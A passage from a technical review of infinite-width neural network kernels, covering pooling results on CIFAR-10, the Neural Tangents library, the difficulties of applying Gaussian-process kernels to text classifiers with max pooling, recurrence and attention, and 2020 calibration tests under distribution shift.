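With three layers, the kernels are more accurate than the networks. With four or more, the pooled networks are more accurate by five to seven percentage points. With flattening, the networks improve steadily with depth, while the kernel's accuracy peaks at around six layers. Arora and colleagues conclude that finite width has benefits that the fixed-kernel regime does not capture.

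### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Global average pooling treats an image with an object in the centre and a shifted copy with the object wrapped around the edge as the same image. Li and colleagues note that such shifts create unrealistic images and propose *local average pooling*, which allows shifts of at most c pixels in each direction. Setting c = 0 gives flattening, and setting c to the full width of the image gives global pooling. The kernel is a weighted sum over the same position pairs for every c, so once these pairs are computed, trying every value of c takes almost no extra computation.

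Li and colleagues computed both kinds of kernel for all of CIFAR-10, which took roughly 1,000 GPU hours. The NNGP kernel with eight convolutional layers gave these accuracies:

| Kernel | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flattening | 65.5% |
| Global average pooling | 77.9% |
| Local average pooling, c = 16 | 80.8% |
| The same, with mirrored copies of the training images | 82.2% |
| Local average pooling, c = 12, with mirrored copies and patch preprocessing | 88.9% |

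With five layers, the best accuracy for local pooling alone was 80.4%. The patch preprocessing draws 2,048 random patches of 5 × 5 pixels from the training images, normalises them, and uses them as the filters of an extra first layer. These filters depend on the training images but not on their labels, so the predictive variance still does not depend on the labels. The result with this preprocessing matched AlexNet, a trained convolutional network from 2012. The tangent kernel did slightly worse, with a best accuracy of 88.4%.

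The best amount of pooling depends on the data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothes, c = 4 worked best. With five layers, the NNGP kernel was slightly less accurate with global pooling (91.3%) than with none (91.5%). Li and colleagues suspect that shifts matter less there because the clothes are already centred. The choice of c also changes the variances, since it determines how much labelling one image reduces the uncertainty about shifted copies of it.

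Pooling, data augmentation, preprocessing and more computing power raised the accuracy of fixed neural kernels from 67.1% to 91.2% in five years. Adlam and colleagues reached the higher figure in 2023.

All these figures are accuracies. Tests of calibration followed in 2020. Pooling had already caused trouble with the variances in 2019, when Novak and colleagues ran into numerical problems computing the negative log-likelihood of a pooled residual network on CIFAR-10. They suspected that the ill-conditioned kernel matrix was the cause.

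### The Neural Tangents library

In Neural Tangents, a user writes down a network as a list of layers. Each layer comes with three functions. One draws random weights, one computes the layer's output in a finite network, and one turns the kernel entering the layer into the kernel leaving it. The library chains the kernel functions in the same order as the layers:

| Layer | What it does to the NNGP kernel |
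|---|---|
| Fully connected | Multiplies it by α and adds β |
| Convolutional | Averages it over the filter with a fixed displacement, multiplies by α and adds β |
| Nonlinearity | Replaces each entry with E[φ(u)φ(v)] |
| Flattening | Averages over matching positions |
| Global average pooling | Averages over all pairs of positions |
| Sum of two branches | Adds the kernels of the branches |
| Dropout | Raises the variances and leaves the covariances unchanged |

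The software computes the tangent kernel alongside the NNGP kernel, in similar steps. The tangent kernel's recursion needs the NNGP kernel as an intermediate result, so computing the first also produces the second with no extra computation. The software determines which position pairs the architecture requires, and so automatically does less computation for a network without pooling. It raises an error if a nonlinearity does not directly follow a layer with random weights, since the nonlinearity's inputs might then not be Gaussian. Given training data, it also returns the posterior mean and covariance under K and the mean and covariance of an infinite ensemble.

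The documentation, Neural Tangents' *nt.stax*, lists the layers with analytic kernels:

- layers with weights, namely fully connected, convolutional, transposed convolutional and locally connected layers, and global self-attention, in which every position draws on all the others
- average and sum pooling, either global or over a small window
- flattening, dropout, image resizing, and *layer normalisation*, which rescales the activations of each input separately
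- aggregation over the neighbours in a graph
- sums, products and concatenations of branches
- nonlinearities including the ReLU and leaky ReLU, the absolute value, the error function, GELU, sine, cosine, exponential, Gaussian and polynomials

For other nonlinearities, such as tanh, the library can compute the integral numerically. It lacks batch normalisation. If a network contains a layer that the library lacks, the library can estimate the kernel by sampling random finite networks, with the drawbacks described above. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the code as archived, with its last change in March 2024.

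Maximum pooling, which keeps the largest response of each filter instead of the average, also has no known closed-form kernel, according to Novak and colleagues. Image classifiers can use average pooling instead, but the standard convolutional classifier for text uses maximum pooling.

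## 2019 to 2020: why the method did not carry over easily to text classifiers

The standard convolutional classifier for text, the *text CNN*, slides its filters along a sequence of word vectors and keeps only each filter's largest response. People who sort documents with it often want uncertainty estimates so that they can pass the doubtful ones to an expert. In *Mitigating Uncertainty in Document Classification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared several estimates for this purpose. They called the method of Lee and colleagues computationally efficient, but thought its kernel-based design made it "not straightforward" to apply to deep text classifiers. They did not explain the difficulties, some of which are much more serious than others.

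### A comparison on newsgroup posts

Zhang and colleagues represented each word by a *GloVe* vector, a list of 200 numbers derived from the words that appear near it in Wikipedia articles. Their text CNN had filters that covered three, four or five consecutive words, so a three-word filter had 600 weights. For each filter, the network kept the largest response anywhere in the document, which gave 300 features per document regardless of length. A dropout layer and a fully connected softmax layer followed.

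To estimate uncertainty, they used Monte Carlo dropout with 100 runs per document. They also proposed a variant, *dropout entropy*, which counts how often the model predicts each class in the 100 runs and computes the entropy of the counts. The entropy is zero if the model always predicts the same class. Another variant, metric learning, adds a training penalty that pulls documents of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart.

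The main test used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of 20,000 posts from 20 discussion groups, with 70% of the posts for training and 20% for testing. The score was micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every document has exactly one class.

| Method | All test documents | Most uncertain 20% removed | Most uncertain 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.637 | 0.670 | 0.689 |
| Text CNN, dropout | 0.758 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
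| Text CNN, dropout entropy | 0.760 | 0.849 | 0.917 |
| Text CNN, dropout entropy and metric learning | 0.781 | 0.878 | 0.944 |

This comparison put the Gaussian process at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues ran Lee and colleagues' public code, which computes the kernel of a fully connected network, at its default settings, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned the settings extensively. Zhang and colleagues also do not say how they turned documents of different lengths into the fixed-length inputs that a fully connected network needs.

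The Gaussian process is missing, without explanation, from their tables for 50,000 IMDb film reviews and 272,630 Amazon product reviews. Computation could be the reason for Amazon, where the kernel matrix of the 191,000 training reviews would occupy about 290 gigabytes. It is an unlikely reason for IMDb, where solving the linear system for 35,000 training reviews would take about a minute at the speed that Lee and colleagues reported.

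### Weak accuracy and weak ranking

A low score after removing the uncertain documents can mean that the classifier makes many errors or that its uncertainty is not higher on the documents it gets wrong. We can tell these apart by using the scores to calculate how many errors each group of removed documents contained. The table gives these counts for 1,000 test documents, sorted from most to least uncertain.

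| Documents | Errors of the Gaussian process | Errors of the text CNN with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 56 | 55 |
| 101 to 200 | 43 | 49 |
| 201 to 300 | 39 | 34 |
| 301 to 400 | 39 | 32 |
| 401 to 1,000 | 187 (31 per hundred) | 73 (12 per hundred) |

The Gaussian process made 363 errors and the network made 242. Removing 400 documents eliminated 49% of the Gaussian process's errors and 70% of the network's, while removing 400 at random would eliminate 40%. Ranking documents by the Gaussian process's variance caught a first batch of errors, but after the first 200 documents the ranking was only slightly better than random.

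If the Gaussian process had also caught 70% of its errors, it would have scored about 0.82 on the remaining documents instead of 0.689. Weak ranking therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gap to the network's 0.879, and weak accuracy for the rest.

The weak ranking may come partly from ranking by predictive variance, which in a Gaussian process is the same for every class and does not depend on the labels. A post that falls between two similar newsgroups has a low variance if both groups have many training posts nearby, even though its class is doubtful. The means reflect this doubt. Suppose two posts have a standard deviation of 0.2 for each class, and the two highest means are 0.60 and 0.10 for the first post and 0.35 and 0.33 for the second. The difference between two independent class values has a standard deviation of 0.28, so the leading class is ahead by 1.8 standard deviations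 for the first post and only 0.07 for the second. A ranking by variance alone treats the two posts alike. Zhang and colleagues do not say which quantity they ranked by.

Another method in the comparison scored each document by its distance from the training documents in the network's feature space. It also ranked the documents poorly, and the 400 removed documents included only 45% of the errors. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the text CNN with a recurrent network, the distance score caught 62% of the errors, about as many as dropout. Distance from the training data can therefore be a reasonable guide to errors, depending on the features used to measure it.

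### Documents of unequal length

A fully connected network takes a fixed number of inputs, but documents vary in length. With 200 numbers per word, a 200-word document has 40,000 inputs and a 300-word document has 60,000. The simplest fix is to pad the shorter document with zeros, but the kernel then compares the documents position by position. For example, "dog bites man", padded with one empty position at the end, has no word in the same position as "the dog bites man". If different words have orthogonal vectors, the dot product of the two inputs is zero, as it would be for two sentences with no words in common.

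Padding also makes the prior variance depend on length. In a ReLU network without biases, K(x, x) is proportional to the squared norm of the input, so a document with twice as many words has about twice the prior variance. A long document could look uncertain for that reason alone. Lee and colleagues had avoided this problem by scaling all their images to the same norm.

Averaging the word vectors gives every document the same number of inputs, but it reverses the effect of length on the prior variance. The average of T orthogonal vectors has a squared norm proportional to 1/T, so longer documents have smaller prior variances. Rescaling each average to a fixed norm removes the effect.

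### Word order, in a small example

Averaging word embeddings discards word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average, so they have the same covariance with every other document and the same predictive mean and variance. A noise-free label for one reduces the predictive variance at the other to zero.

Convolution followed by average pooling keeps some of the word order and accepts texts of any length. The kernel is the average of E[φ(u)φ(v)] over all pairs of windows, one from each text, where u and v are the filter responses at the two windows and φ is the activation function. For example, a ReLU network without biases could have filters that cover two words, orthogonal vectors for different words, and weights scaled so that the covariance between u and v is the number of positions where the two windows have the same word. The response at each window then has variance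 2.

"Dog bites man" has the windows *dog bites* and *bites man*, and "man bites dog" has *man bites* and *bites dog*. *Dog bites* and *man bites* share their second word, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 0.5. *Bites man* and *bites dog* share their first word, so they have the same covariance and correlation. The other two pairs have no word in the same position, so their correlation is 0.

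With variance 2, the ReLU formula gives 1 for a correlation of 1, 0.61 for a correlation of 0.5, and 0.32 for a correlation of 0. Therefore

K(dog bites man, man bites dog) = (0.61 + 0.32 + 0.32 + 0.61)/4 = 0.46

K(dog bites man, dog bites man) = (1 + 0.32 + 0.32 + 1)/4 = 0.66

The second sentence paired with itself also gives 0.66, so the correlation between the two sentences is 0.46/0.66 = 0.70. The next table shows the variance that remains for three other sentences after conditioning on one noise-free label for "dog bites man". The row for averaged word vectors assumes a linear model on top of the average.

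| Kernel | "man bites dog" | "the dog bites man" | "cats chase birds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Convolution and average pooling | 51% | 17% | 77% |

The convolutional kernel gives the highest similarity to the sentence with an added word, which is sensible, because the windows *dog bites* and *bites man* both recur in that sentence, one position later. The four-word sentence has three windows, so this comparison averages over six pairs of windows, and the unequal lengths cause no difficulty.

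### Word vectors that do not adapt

Zhang and colleagues used the GloVe vectors as a starting point for the network. Ordinary training can adapt these vectors to the task, for instance by separating "good" from "bad", which have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences. A Gaussian process keeps the vectors fixed, and the labels affect its kernel only through a few settings, such as the weight variance.

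The choice of word vectors matters even for a trained network. When Zhang and colleagues started the text CNN from random word vectors instead of GloVe, its micro-F1 on 20 Newsgroups fell from 0.760 to 0.659, almost to the level of the Gaussian process. Random vectors would be even worse for a kernel, because they are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. "Good" would be about as far from "excellent" as from "table", and no training could bring them closer.

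### Position pairs

With average pooling, each convolutional layer needs a covariance between every position in one document and every position in the other. A 200-word document and a 300-word document have 60,000 such position pairs, compared with about a million for two CIFAR-10 images. The 14,000 training documents of 20 Newsgroups form 98 million document pairs. If the library timings for image kernels scale to documents, computing one convolutional layer for all these document pairs would take roughly twelve minutes on one GPU.

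The number of covariances needed for each pair of documents grows with the square of the document length. At 1,000 words per document, it is the same as for a pair of images, and the same calculation takes about three and a half hours per layer. Deep convolutional kernels therefore take a lot of computation for long documents, but the text CNN has only one convolutional layer.

### Maximum pooling still gives a Gaussian process

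Write zⱼ(x, p) for the response of filter j at window p of document x. The text CNN keeps

mⱼ(x) = maxₚ zⱼ(x, p)

and computes each output as a bias plus Σⱼ Vⱼmⱼ(x). A ReLU before the maximum would only replace a negative maximum by zero, which rarely happens in a document with hundreds of windows, so we can leave it out.

The filters have independent random weights, so the lists of maxima that different filters produce for a set of documents are independent and have the same distribution. The central limit theorem applies exactly as it does to hidden units in a fully connected network. As the number of filters grows, the outputs become a Gaussian process with kernel

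K(x, x′) = β + αE[m(x)m(x′)]

When a network uses three filter lengths, its kernel is the sum of the kernels for each length. Novak and colleagues had already listed maximum pooling among the operations their proof for deep convolutional networks might extend to.

Max pooling makes the average that defines the kernel hard to compute. With average pooling, the kernel splits into a sum of averages over two variables each, and every one of them has a formula. A maximum does not split this way, because whether a window has the largest response depends on all the others. For documents of 200 and 300 words and filters of three words, the average is a single integral over 198 + 298 = 496 correlated Gaussian variables.

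### Which maxima have a formula

If each text has only two windows, a formula exists for any correlations. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them:

max(u₁, u₂) = ½(u₁ + u₂) + ½|u₁ − u₂|

Multiplying this by the same expression for v₁ and v₂ gives four terms. Two of them combine a sum with a distance. They average to zero, because reversing the sign of every variable reverses the sign of the sum but not that of the distance. This leaves

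E[max(u₁, u₂) max(v₁, v₂)] = ¼E[(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)] + ¼E[|u₁ − u₂| |v₁ − v₂|]

The first average is a sum of four covariances. For the second, let a and b be Gaussian variables with mean zero, standard deviations s and t, and correlation ρ. Then

E[|a| |b|] = (2/π) s t (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ arcsin ρ)

This gives a correlation of 0.61 between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". A noise-free label for one leaves 63% of the variance at the other, compared with 51% under average pooling. The same label leaves 90% of the variance at "cats chase birds".

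Liang, Tian and Cheng (2022), in *Deep Maxout Network Gaussian Process*, solved a related problem with more than two variables. A *maxout* unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and outputs the largest. Each sum has its own weights, so it is independent of the other sums. A sum's values at two different inputs are correlated, and this correlation is the same for every sum, so the kernel depends on a single correlation. For two sums, it is the ReLU kernel with rescaled inputs. For more than two, Liang and colleagues computed the integral numerically on a grid of correlations and interpolated, much as Lee and colleagues had done for nonlinearities without a formula. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the Gaussian process was almost always more accurate than finite maxout networks.

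This approach does not extend to the text CNN. The CNN applies the same filter to every window, so the responses at two windows are correlated whenever the windows have the same or similar words in matching places. A repeated phrase, for example, correlates the responses at windows that are far apart. Each pair of documents therefore has its own 496-by-496 correlation matrix, so a table cannot cover every pair.

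Even the distribution of a single maximum is hard to work with. *Single-shot Bayesian approximation for neural networks* (2023) replaces the repeated runs of Monte Carlo dropout with formulas that carry a mean and a variance through the network. The paper reports no known closed form for the maximum of more than two Gaussian variables. Its method assumes that the variables are independent and takes the maximum of two at a time, using the exact mean and variance for each step. The result is approximate because the larger of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian.

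The derivative rule for the ReLU kernel has a counterpart for maxima. The derivative of E[m(x)m(x′)] with respect to the covariance between window p in x and window p′ in x′ is the probability that p has the largest response in x and p′ has the largest in x′. If one text has 198 windows and the other has 298, this is the probability that 494 correlated Gaussian differences are all positive. The difficulty is that such *orthant probabilities* have simple formulas in two and three dimensions but generally not in four or more.

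### A nearly constant kernel

Maximum pooling also makes the prior correlations between long documents very high. Suppose a document has 200 windows whose responses are independent, with variance 1. The largest response, m(x), then has a mean of about 2.75 and a variance of only about 0.16. E[m(x)m(x′)] is 2.75² = 7.6 for two unrelated documents and 7.6 + 0.16 for a document paired with itself. The correlation is therefore 0.98, so a noise-free label for one document removes about 96% of the prior variance at any other, even an unrelated one.

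Average pooling after a ReLU has the same effect, with a correlation of 0.99 under the same assumptions, because the average of many non-negative responses hardly varies. In both cases, most of the prior variance belongs to an offset that all documents share. A few labels determine this offset, and only the much smaller remainder distinguishes one document from another. Meaningful error bars require scaling the kernel so that this remainder matches the scale of the labels. The nearly equal entries also make the kernel matrix ill-conditioned, so computing with it requires high numerical precision.

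### Estimating the kernel with random filters

Sampling avoids the 496-dimensional integral. Novak and colleagues used it for image kernels with average pooling. One draws many random filters, slides each over every document, and records its maximum response in each. For each pair of documents, one then averages the product of the two maxima over all the filters.

Estimating the predictive variance takes far more filters than estimating a small correlation between two documents. After subtracting the shared offset, the standard error of such a correlation is about 1/√F for F filters, or 0.01 for 10,000 filters. If the features are Gaussian and the labels have no noise, the estimated variance with n training documents is on average 1 − n/F times the true one. With the 14,000 training documents of 20 Newsgroups, 28,000 filters would halve the estimated variances, and 14,000 or fewer would reduce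 them to zero. A million filters would make them only 1.4% too small. These figures are approximate because the maxima are not exactly Gaussian.

Using a million filters is practical for a network with one convolutional layer. If each document has 300 words, the 14,000 documents have 4.2 million windows, and a three-word filter needs 600 multiplications per window. A million filters therefore need 2.5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, which take about four minutes on a GPU that performs ten trillion per second. Sampling each pair of documents separately would be much slower, because every pair would need its own draws from a 496-dimensional distribution.

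So the maximum makes the text CNN's kernel inconvenient to compute, but not impossible. In practice, software support has been a more immediate obstacle. *Training-Free Neural Active Learning with Initialization-Robustness Guarantees* (2023), which uses kernels to choose examples for people to label, reports that the Neural Tangents library supports average pooling but not maximum pooling. Its experiments with infinite-width kernels therefore used only fully connected networks.

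### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its *state*, using the same weight matrix W at every step. The layer-by-layer derivation fails here because it requires each layer's random weights to be independent of everything computed before, whereas a recurrent network multiplies by W again after its state already depends on W.

Yang, in *Tensor Programs I* (2019), proved that the Gaussian limit still holds when the same weight matrix W is reused. The result of one multiplication by W depends only on how W acts in a single direction. In a very wide network this is a tiny part of W, and the rest is still random and Gaussian, so the next multiplication behaves almost as if W had been newly drawn. The results of these multiplications are still correlated, and Yang's theorem gives the correlations.

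Yang describes a network as a program with three kinds of step: multiplying a vector by a random Gaussian matrix, adding vectors, and applying a nonlinear function unit by unit to one or more vectors. The covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances between their terms. Two vectors obtained by multiplying φ(u) and φ(v) by the same matrix have covariance αE[φ(u)φ(v)], and vectors obtained from different matrices have covariance zero. Any network that can be written as such a program becomes a Gaussian process, provided that its nonlinear functions grow more slowly than the exponential of the squared input. This includes recurrent, convolutional and residual networks and batch normalisation, and an extended version of the program language covers layer normalisation and attention. The theorem also covers maximum pooling, which is a nonlinear function of several vectors, but one still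 has to compute the expectation.

The theorem also extends Gaussian processes to texts of different lengths. Yang used a seven-word sentence about a fox that jumps over a dog, and a nine-word version with "quick" and "lazy" added. A recurrent network that outputs one number after each word gives 16 numbers for the two sentences, and in the infinite-width limit all 16 are jointly Gaussian. In a test with 100,000 random networks of 1,000 units each, the final outputs for the two sentences closely matched the predicted distribution.

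For the simplest recurrent network, the covariance between the state after word i of one text and the state after word j of another is

C(i, j) = β + γ wᵢ·w′ⱼ/d + αE[φ(u)φ(v)]

Here wᵢ and w′ⱼ are the two word vectors, d is their dimension, and γ sets the variance of the input weights. The variables u and v are the states after word i − 1 of the first text and word j − 1 of the second. The last term is absent for the first word of either text.

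The recursion moves back through both texts one word at a time. If the network classifies a document from its final state alone, the kernel between documents of 200 and 300 words needs only about 200 covariances between them, not 60,000. But the kernel then compares the last word with the last, the second-to-last with the second-to-last, and so on. All three words of "dog bites man" line up with "the dog bites man", but only the final word matches in "dog bites the man". This alignment also explains why, in Yang's example, the state after "lazy" in the longer sentence is highly correlated with the state after "dog" in the shorter one, although the two words have dissimilar vectors. The five words before "lazy" are the same as the five before "dog".

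Practitioners usually preferred recurrent networks such as the *GRU* (gated recurrent unit), whose gates control how much of the old state to keep at each step. Computing its kernel requires the average of a product of gate values from every step of both texts being compared. *Tensor Programs I* calls the general integral "hopeless", but if the error function replaces the usual S-shaped curves, the average becomes an orthant probability, which a standard numerical routine can estimate. Yang published code for the kernels of the simple recurrent network, the GRU, the transformer and a fully connected network with batch normalisation. For all four, the difference between simulated and theoretical kernels shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the width. These tests used untrained networks, so they did not measure how well the kernels classify text.

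### Attention needs many heads

In an attention layer, the output at each position is a weighted average of features from all positions. To get the weights, the layer computes two lists of numbers for each position, a *query* and a *key*, both of the same length. It takes the dot product of every query with every key, divides by the square root of that length, and applies a softmax.

*Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) showed that widening a single-head attention layer is not enough to produce a Gaussian process. For a text of ten words, the attention weights form a 10-by-10 matrix, however long the queries and keys are. This matrix stays random in the limit, and every output unit uses the same one. The outputs therefore remain dependent, and each follows a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. This resembles a network whose weight variance is itself random, where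 one random number affects every unit.

Most attention layers combine the results of several *heads*, which are copies of the same computation, each with its own weights. Hron and colleagues proved that the output becomes a Gaussian process when the number of heads also grows to infinity, because the heads' random matrices then average out.

Yang had removed the randomness in another way, by dividing the dot products by the dimension of the queries instead of its square root. The attention weights then converge to constants. But if the queries and keys have independent random weights, the dot products converge to zero and all positions get equal attention, so the layer only averages over positions. Hron and colleagues avoided this by giving queries and keys the same initial weights, so that similar positions attend to each other.

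With the usual square root, the kernel contains an average over the softmax that has no formula, so attention presents the same kind of problem as maximum pooling. Hron and colleagues solved it by replacing the softmax with a function for which a formula exists, such as the identity. In finite networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best validation accuracy was 79.6% with the identity and 71.7% with the softmax. The kernels also needed information about word positions, which they supplied through a covariance that decreases with the distance between relative positions in the text. The fourth word of seven, for example, has relative position 4/7.

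### Film reviews

Hron and colleagues extended the Neural Tangents library, which had previously accepted only fixed-size images or lists of numbers, to texts of any length. They then tested kernels on positive and negative IMDb reviews, after padding or cutting each review to 1,000 *tokens* (words and similar units).

One experiment used 3,200 reviews for training and 1,600 for testing, with two sets of GloVe vectors. The weaker set had 50 numbers per word and came from 6 billion tokens, while the stronger set had 300 and came from 840 billion. The table gives the test accuracy of the NNGP kernels.

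| Kernel | Weaker vectors | Stronger vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 73.0% | 83.8% |
| Averaged word vectors, then fully connected layers | 74.4% | 83.8% |
| Convolution, then average pooling | 81.0% | 84.7% |
| Attention, then average pooling | 80.9% | 83.6% |

The convolutional kernel beat averaged words by eight percentage points with the weaker vectors but by only 0.9 points with the stronger ones, which is about one standard error for 1,600 test reviews. Hron and colleagues conjecture that good word vectors already contain some of what the more complex kernels add. Better vectors raised the accuracy of the simplest kernel by almost 11 points, more than any change of architecture did. The tangent kernels gave similar results.

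With 25,000 training reviews, 25,000 test reviews and the stronger vectors, the Gaussian process reached 85.0% accuracy with averaged words, 85.8% with fully connected layers added, and 86.1% with attention. The text CNN of Zhang and colleagues reached 88.0% with dropout, on a different split with 35,000 training reviews. This gap of about two points is much smaller than the twelve points on 20 Newsgroups, where the Gaussian process had a fully connected kernel at default settings. The tasks differ, since one has two classes and the other 20, but a kernel that suits text evidently recovers much of the lost accuracy. Both results were well below the state of the art at the time, which Hron and colleagues put at 97.4%.

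Hron and colleagues reported only accuracies. They did not test whether the predictive variances from the same kernel matrices were larger for misclassified reviews, or whether the resulting confidences were calibrated.

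## 2020: tests of calibration under distribution shift

In 2020 Adlam and colleagues, including Lee, tested the calibration of class probabilities and the uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. The first test of the variances, by Lee and colleagues, had covered neither. The 2020 study used infinite-width kernels in three ways: under a softmax, in regression on the labels, and on the features of a pre-trained image network.

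### A softmax on the Gaussian process

The softmax model draws one function per class from the Gaussian process and, like an ordinary classifier, passes the ten values at each image through a softmax to get class probabilities. The posterior has no closed form, so Adlam and colleagues sampled it with *elliptical slice sampling*. Each step mixes the current scores of all the training images with a fresh draw from the prior, using weights cos t and sin t for a random angle t. If the labels are likely enough under the mixture, it becomes the new state. Otherwise the sampler tries an angle closer to zero.

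With 45,000 training images and ten classes, a state has 450,000 numbers, and each new draw takes about ten billion multiplications. The softmax model therefore loses the advantage of computing a variance without sampling. It was also sensitive to the kernel's settings, which the group chose from 250 trials by the likelihood on 5,000 validation images. To limit computation, the group used only fully connected kernels and convolutional kernels without pooling, the latter with at most two convolutional layers.

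For comparison, they trained a finite network with the same depth, nonlinearity and initial variances, and tuned its width, learning rate and training time separately. The table gives the convolutional results on CIFAR-10, with the negative log-likelihood averaged per image. The last column shows the scores of a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 10%.

| Test images | Measure | Finite network | Gaussian process | Always 10% |
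|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Accuracy | 57.6% | 60.9% | 10% |
| Clean | Calibration error | 0.283 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Clean | Brier score | 0.685 | 0.519 | 0.90 |
| Clean | Negative log-likelihood | 2.18 | 1.12 | 2.30 |
| Strongest fog | Accuracy | 28.7% | 28.9% | 10% |
| Strongest fog | Calibration error | 0.420 | 0.134 | 0 |
| Strongest fog | Brier score | 1.052 | 0.846 | 0.90 |
| Strongest fog | Negative log-likelihood | 3.39 | 2.20 | 2.30 |

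In the strongest fog, the network's probabilities were worse than an uninformed classifier's, while the Gaussian process's were slightly better. The process was still clearly less well calibrated than on clean images. Among the fully connected models, the process was also better calibrated than the network, with calibration errors of 0.072 and 0.209 on clean images.

The convolutional network used settings chosen for the Gaussian process, which might have put it at a disadvantage. When Adlam and colleagues tuned all of its settings from scratch, its accuracy rose to 63.2%, above the process's, but its calibration error was still 0.265.

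A more serious limitation is that the baseline was a single, uncorrected network. *Temperature scaling*, which divides a classifier's scores by one number chosen on validation images, is a simple remedy for overconfidence on clean data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that it works much less well on shifted data, so the results in fog are more informative than those on clean images.

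The group also showed the CIFAR-10 models photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Average confidence was 0.72 for the convolutional network and 0.46 for the process. But the process was also less confident on CIFAR-10 images. The gap between a classifier's average confidence and its accuracy cannot exceed its calibration error, so average confidence on these images was between 0.58 and 0.64 for the process and at most 0.86 for the network. Confidence fell from CIFAR-10 to house numbers by 0.12 to 0.18 for the process and by at most 0.14 for the network. Most of the difference on house numbers comes from the lower confidence of the process on all images rather than from a better ability to recognise unfamiliar ones.

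### The prior and the training

The Gaussian process is the infinite-width limit of the randomly initialised network, so the two start from nearly the same distribution over functions. The process then averages over the posterior, while the network follows gradient descent to a single solution. Adlam and colleagues infer that training, rather than the prior implied by the random initialisation, is partly responsible for the network's poor calibration. An ensemble of the same networks would have sharpened this inference by separating the effect of gradient descent from the effect of relying on one network.

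The prior is not entirely right either. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) used the same kind of softmax model on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and raised the posterior density to the power 1/T, for various values of the *temperature* T. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1. If the prior were correct and the sampling accurate, no other temperature should do better on average, but temperatures below 1 improved both the likelihood and the accuracy.

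Their explanation is that the prior implies too much label noise. In a two-class example, they gave each class score a prior variance of 1,000 (a standard deviation of about 32). Even so, the model assigned a 2% probability to two labels of the same image being different. At T = 0.01 the probability was about 0.4%. People check the labels of collections like CIFAR-10 carefully, so a second label for the same image should almost never differ.

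In Gaussian process regression, a temperature of T is equivalent to multiplying the kernel and the noise variance by T, so choosing a temperature on validation data is another way to choose the scale of the variances. This equivalence does not hold in classification. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reports the same effect in finite Bayesian networks, where low temperatures improved the Brier score and the calibration error of a residual network on CIFAR-10 and of a text classifier on IMDb reviews.

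### Numerical targets

The posterior is exact for numerical targets, so Adlam and colleagues could test the variances directly. They used eight small datasets with 308 to 11,934 examples, split each one 20 times, and chose the settings of a fully connected kernel on validation data. The Gaussian process had the lowest root mean squared error on five of the eight datasets, although two of these were ties at the printed precision. It had the lowest negative log-likelihood on only two of the eight.

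The gap between these counts raises the question of whether the variances added anything to the means. A simple reference is a Gaussian centred on the predicted mean, with the same standard deviation for every test point. If that standard deviation is the root mean squared error r, the average negative log-likelihood is ½ log(2πr²) + ½. This reference uses hindsight, because r comes from the test data. The next table applies it to the Gaussian process and the deep ensembles from the same comparison on five of the datasets.

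| Dataset | Process: error | Process: score | Process: fixed-bar score | Ensemble: error | Ensemble: score | Ensemble: fixed-bar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.07 | 2.65 | 2.54 | 3.28 | 2.41 | 2.61 |
| Concrete strength | 5.25 | 3.19 | 3.08 | 6.03 | 3.06 | 3.22 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.57 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 2.09 | 1.38 | 2.16 |
| Power plant | 3.61 | 2.77 | 2.70 | 4.11 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
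| Yacht hulls | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.88 |

The Gaussian process made smaller errors than the ensemble on all five, but its error bars always scored worse than a fixed one, while the ensemble's always scored better. This is probably because each network in the ensemble outputs its own noise variance for every input, so it can learn from the labels where the data are noisy. The Gaussian process has a single noise variance, and the rest of its variance does not depend on the labels.

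The red wine dataset is an exception. The Gaussian process scored −0.98, compared with about 0.9 for the ensemble and dropout, although its error of 0.57 was only slightly smaller than theirs. A score that low requires very narrow, correct error bars for many wines, as happens when a test wine is identical to a training wine.

### Turning ten Gaussians into class probabilities

Regression on class labels also has an exact posterior, but it gives a Gaussian for each class instead of a probability. Adlam and colleagues defined the probability of a class as the chance that a draw from its Gaussian is larger than the draws from all the others. For the two newsgroup posts in the earlier example, which had equal variances, the leading class beats the runner-up with probability 0.96 for the clear post and 0.53 for the doubtful one. With ten classes there is no formula, so they estimated the probabilities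 by sampling, which takes little compute because the classes are independent.

This is a heuristic because the regression model treats labels as real numbers. It assigns probability to outcomes such as 0.4 for "cat" and −0.2 for "dog", which no label can take, and the resulting confidences are not the Bayesian posterior of any model. Suppose a training set contains very many copies of one ambiguous image, 70% with the first label and 30% with the second. The means for the two classes converge to values 0.4 apart, and the variance of the function shrinks to zero. The first class then almost always has the larger value, so its probability tends to 1 instead of 0.7. Adding the noise variance of the labels, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, to each class gives 0.73, which is close but not exact.

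Adlam and colleagues suggest that the heuristic works because most of the uncertainty in these datasets is epistemic. They also tried two alternatives. The first multiplies the probabilities that a class beats each of the others, and it was calibrated without further adjustment. The second applies a softmax to the means and ignores the variances. With target values of 0 and 1, its confidence for an image that the model fits perfectly is only e/(e + 9), or 23%. After they tuned a temperature on validation images, it was competitive with the heuristic and the first alternative. On this test, then, using the predictive variances had little advantage over fitting a single temperature.

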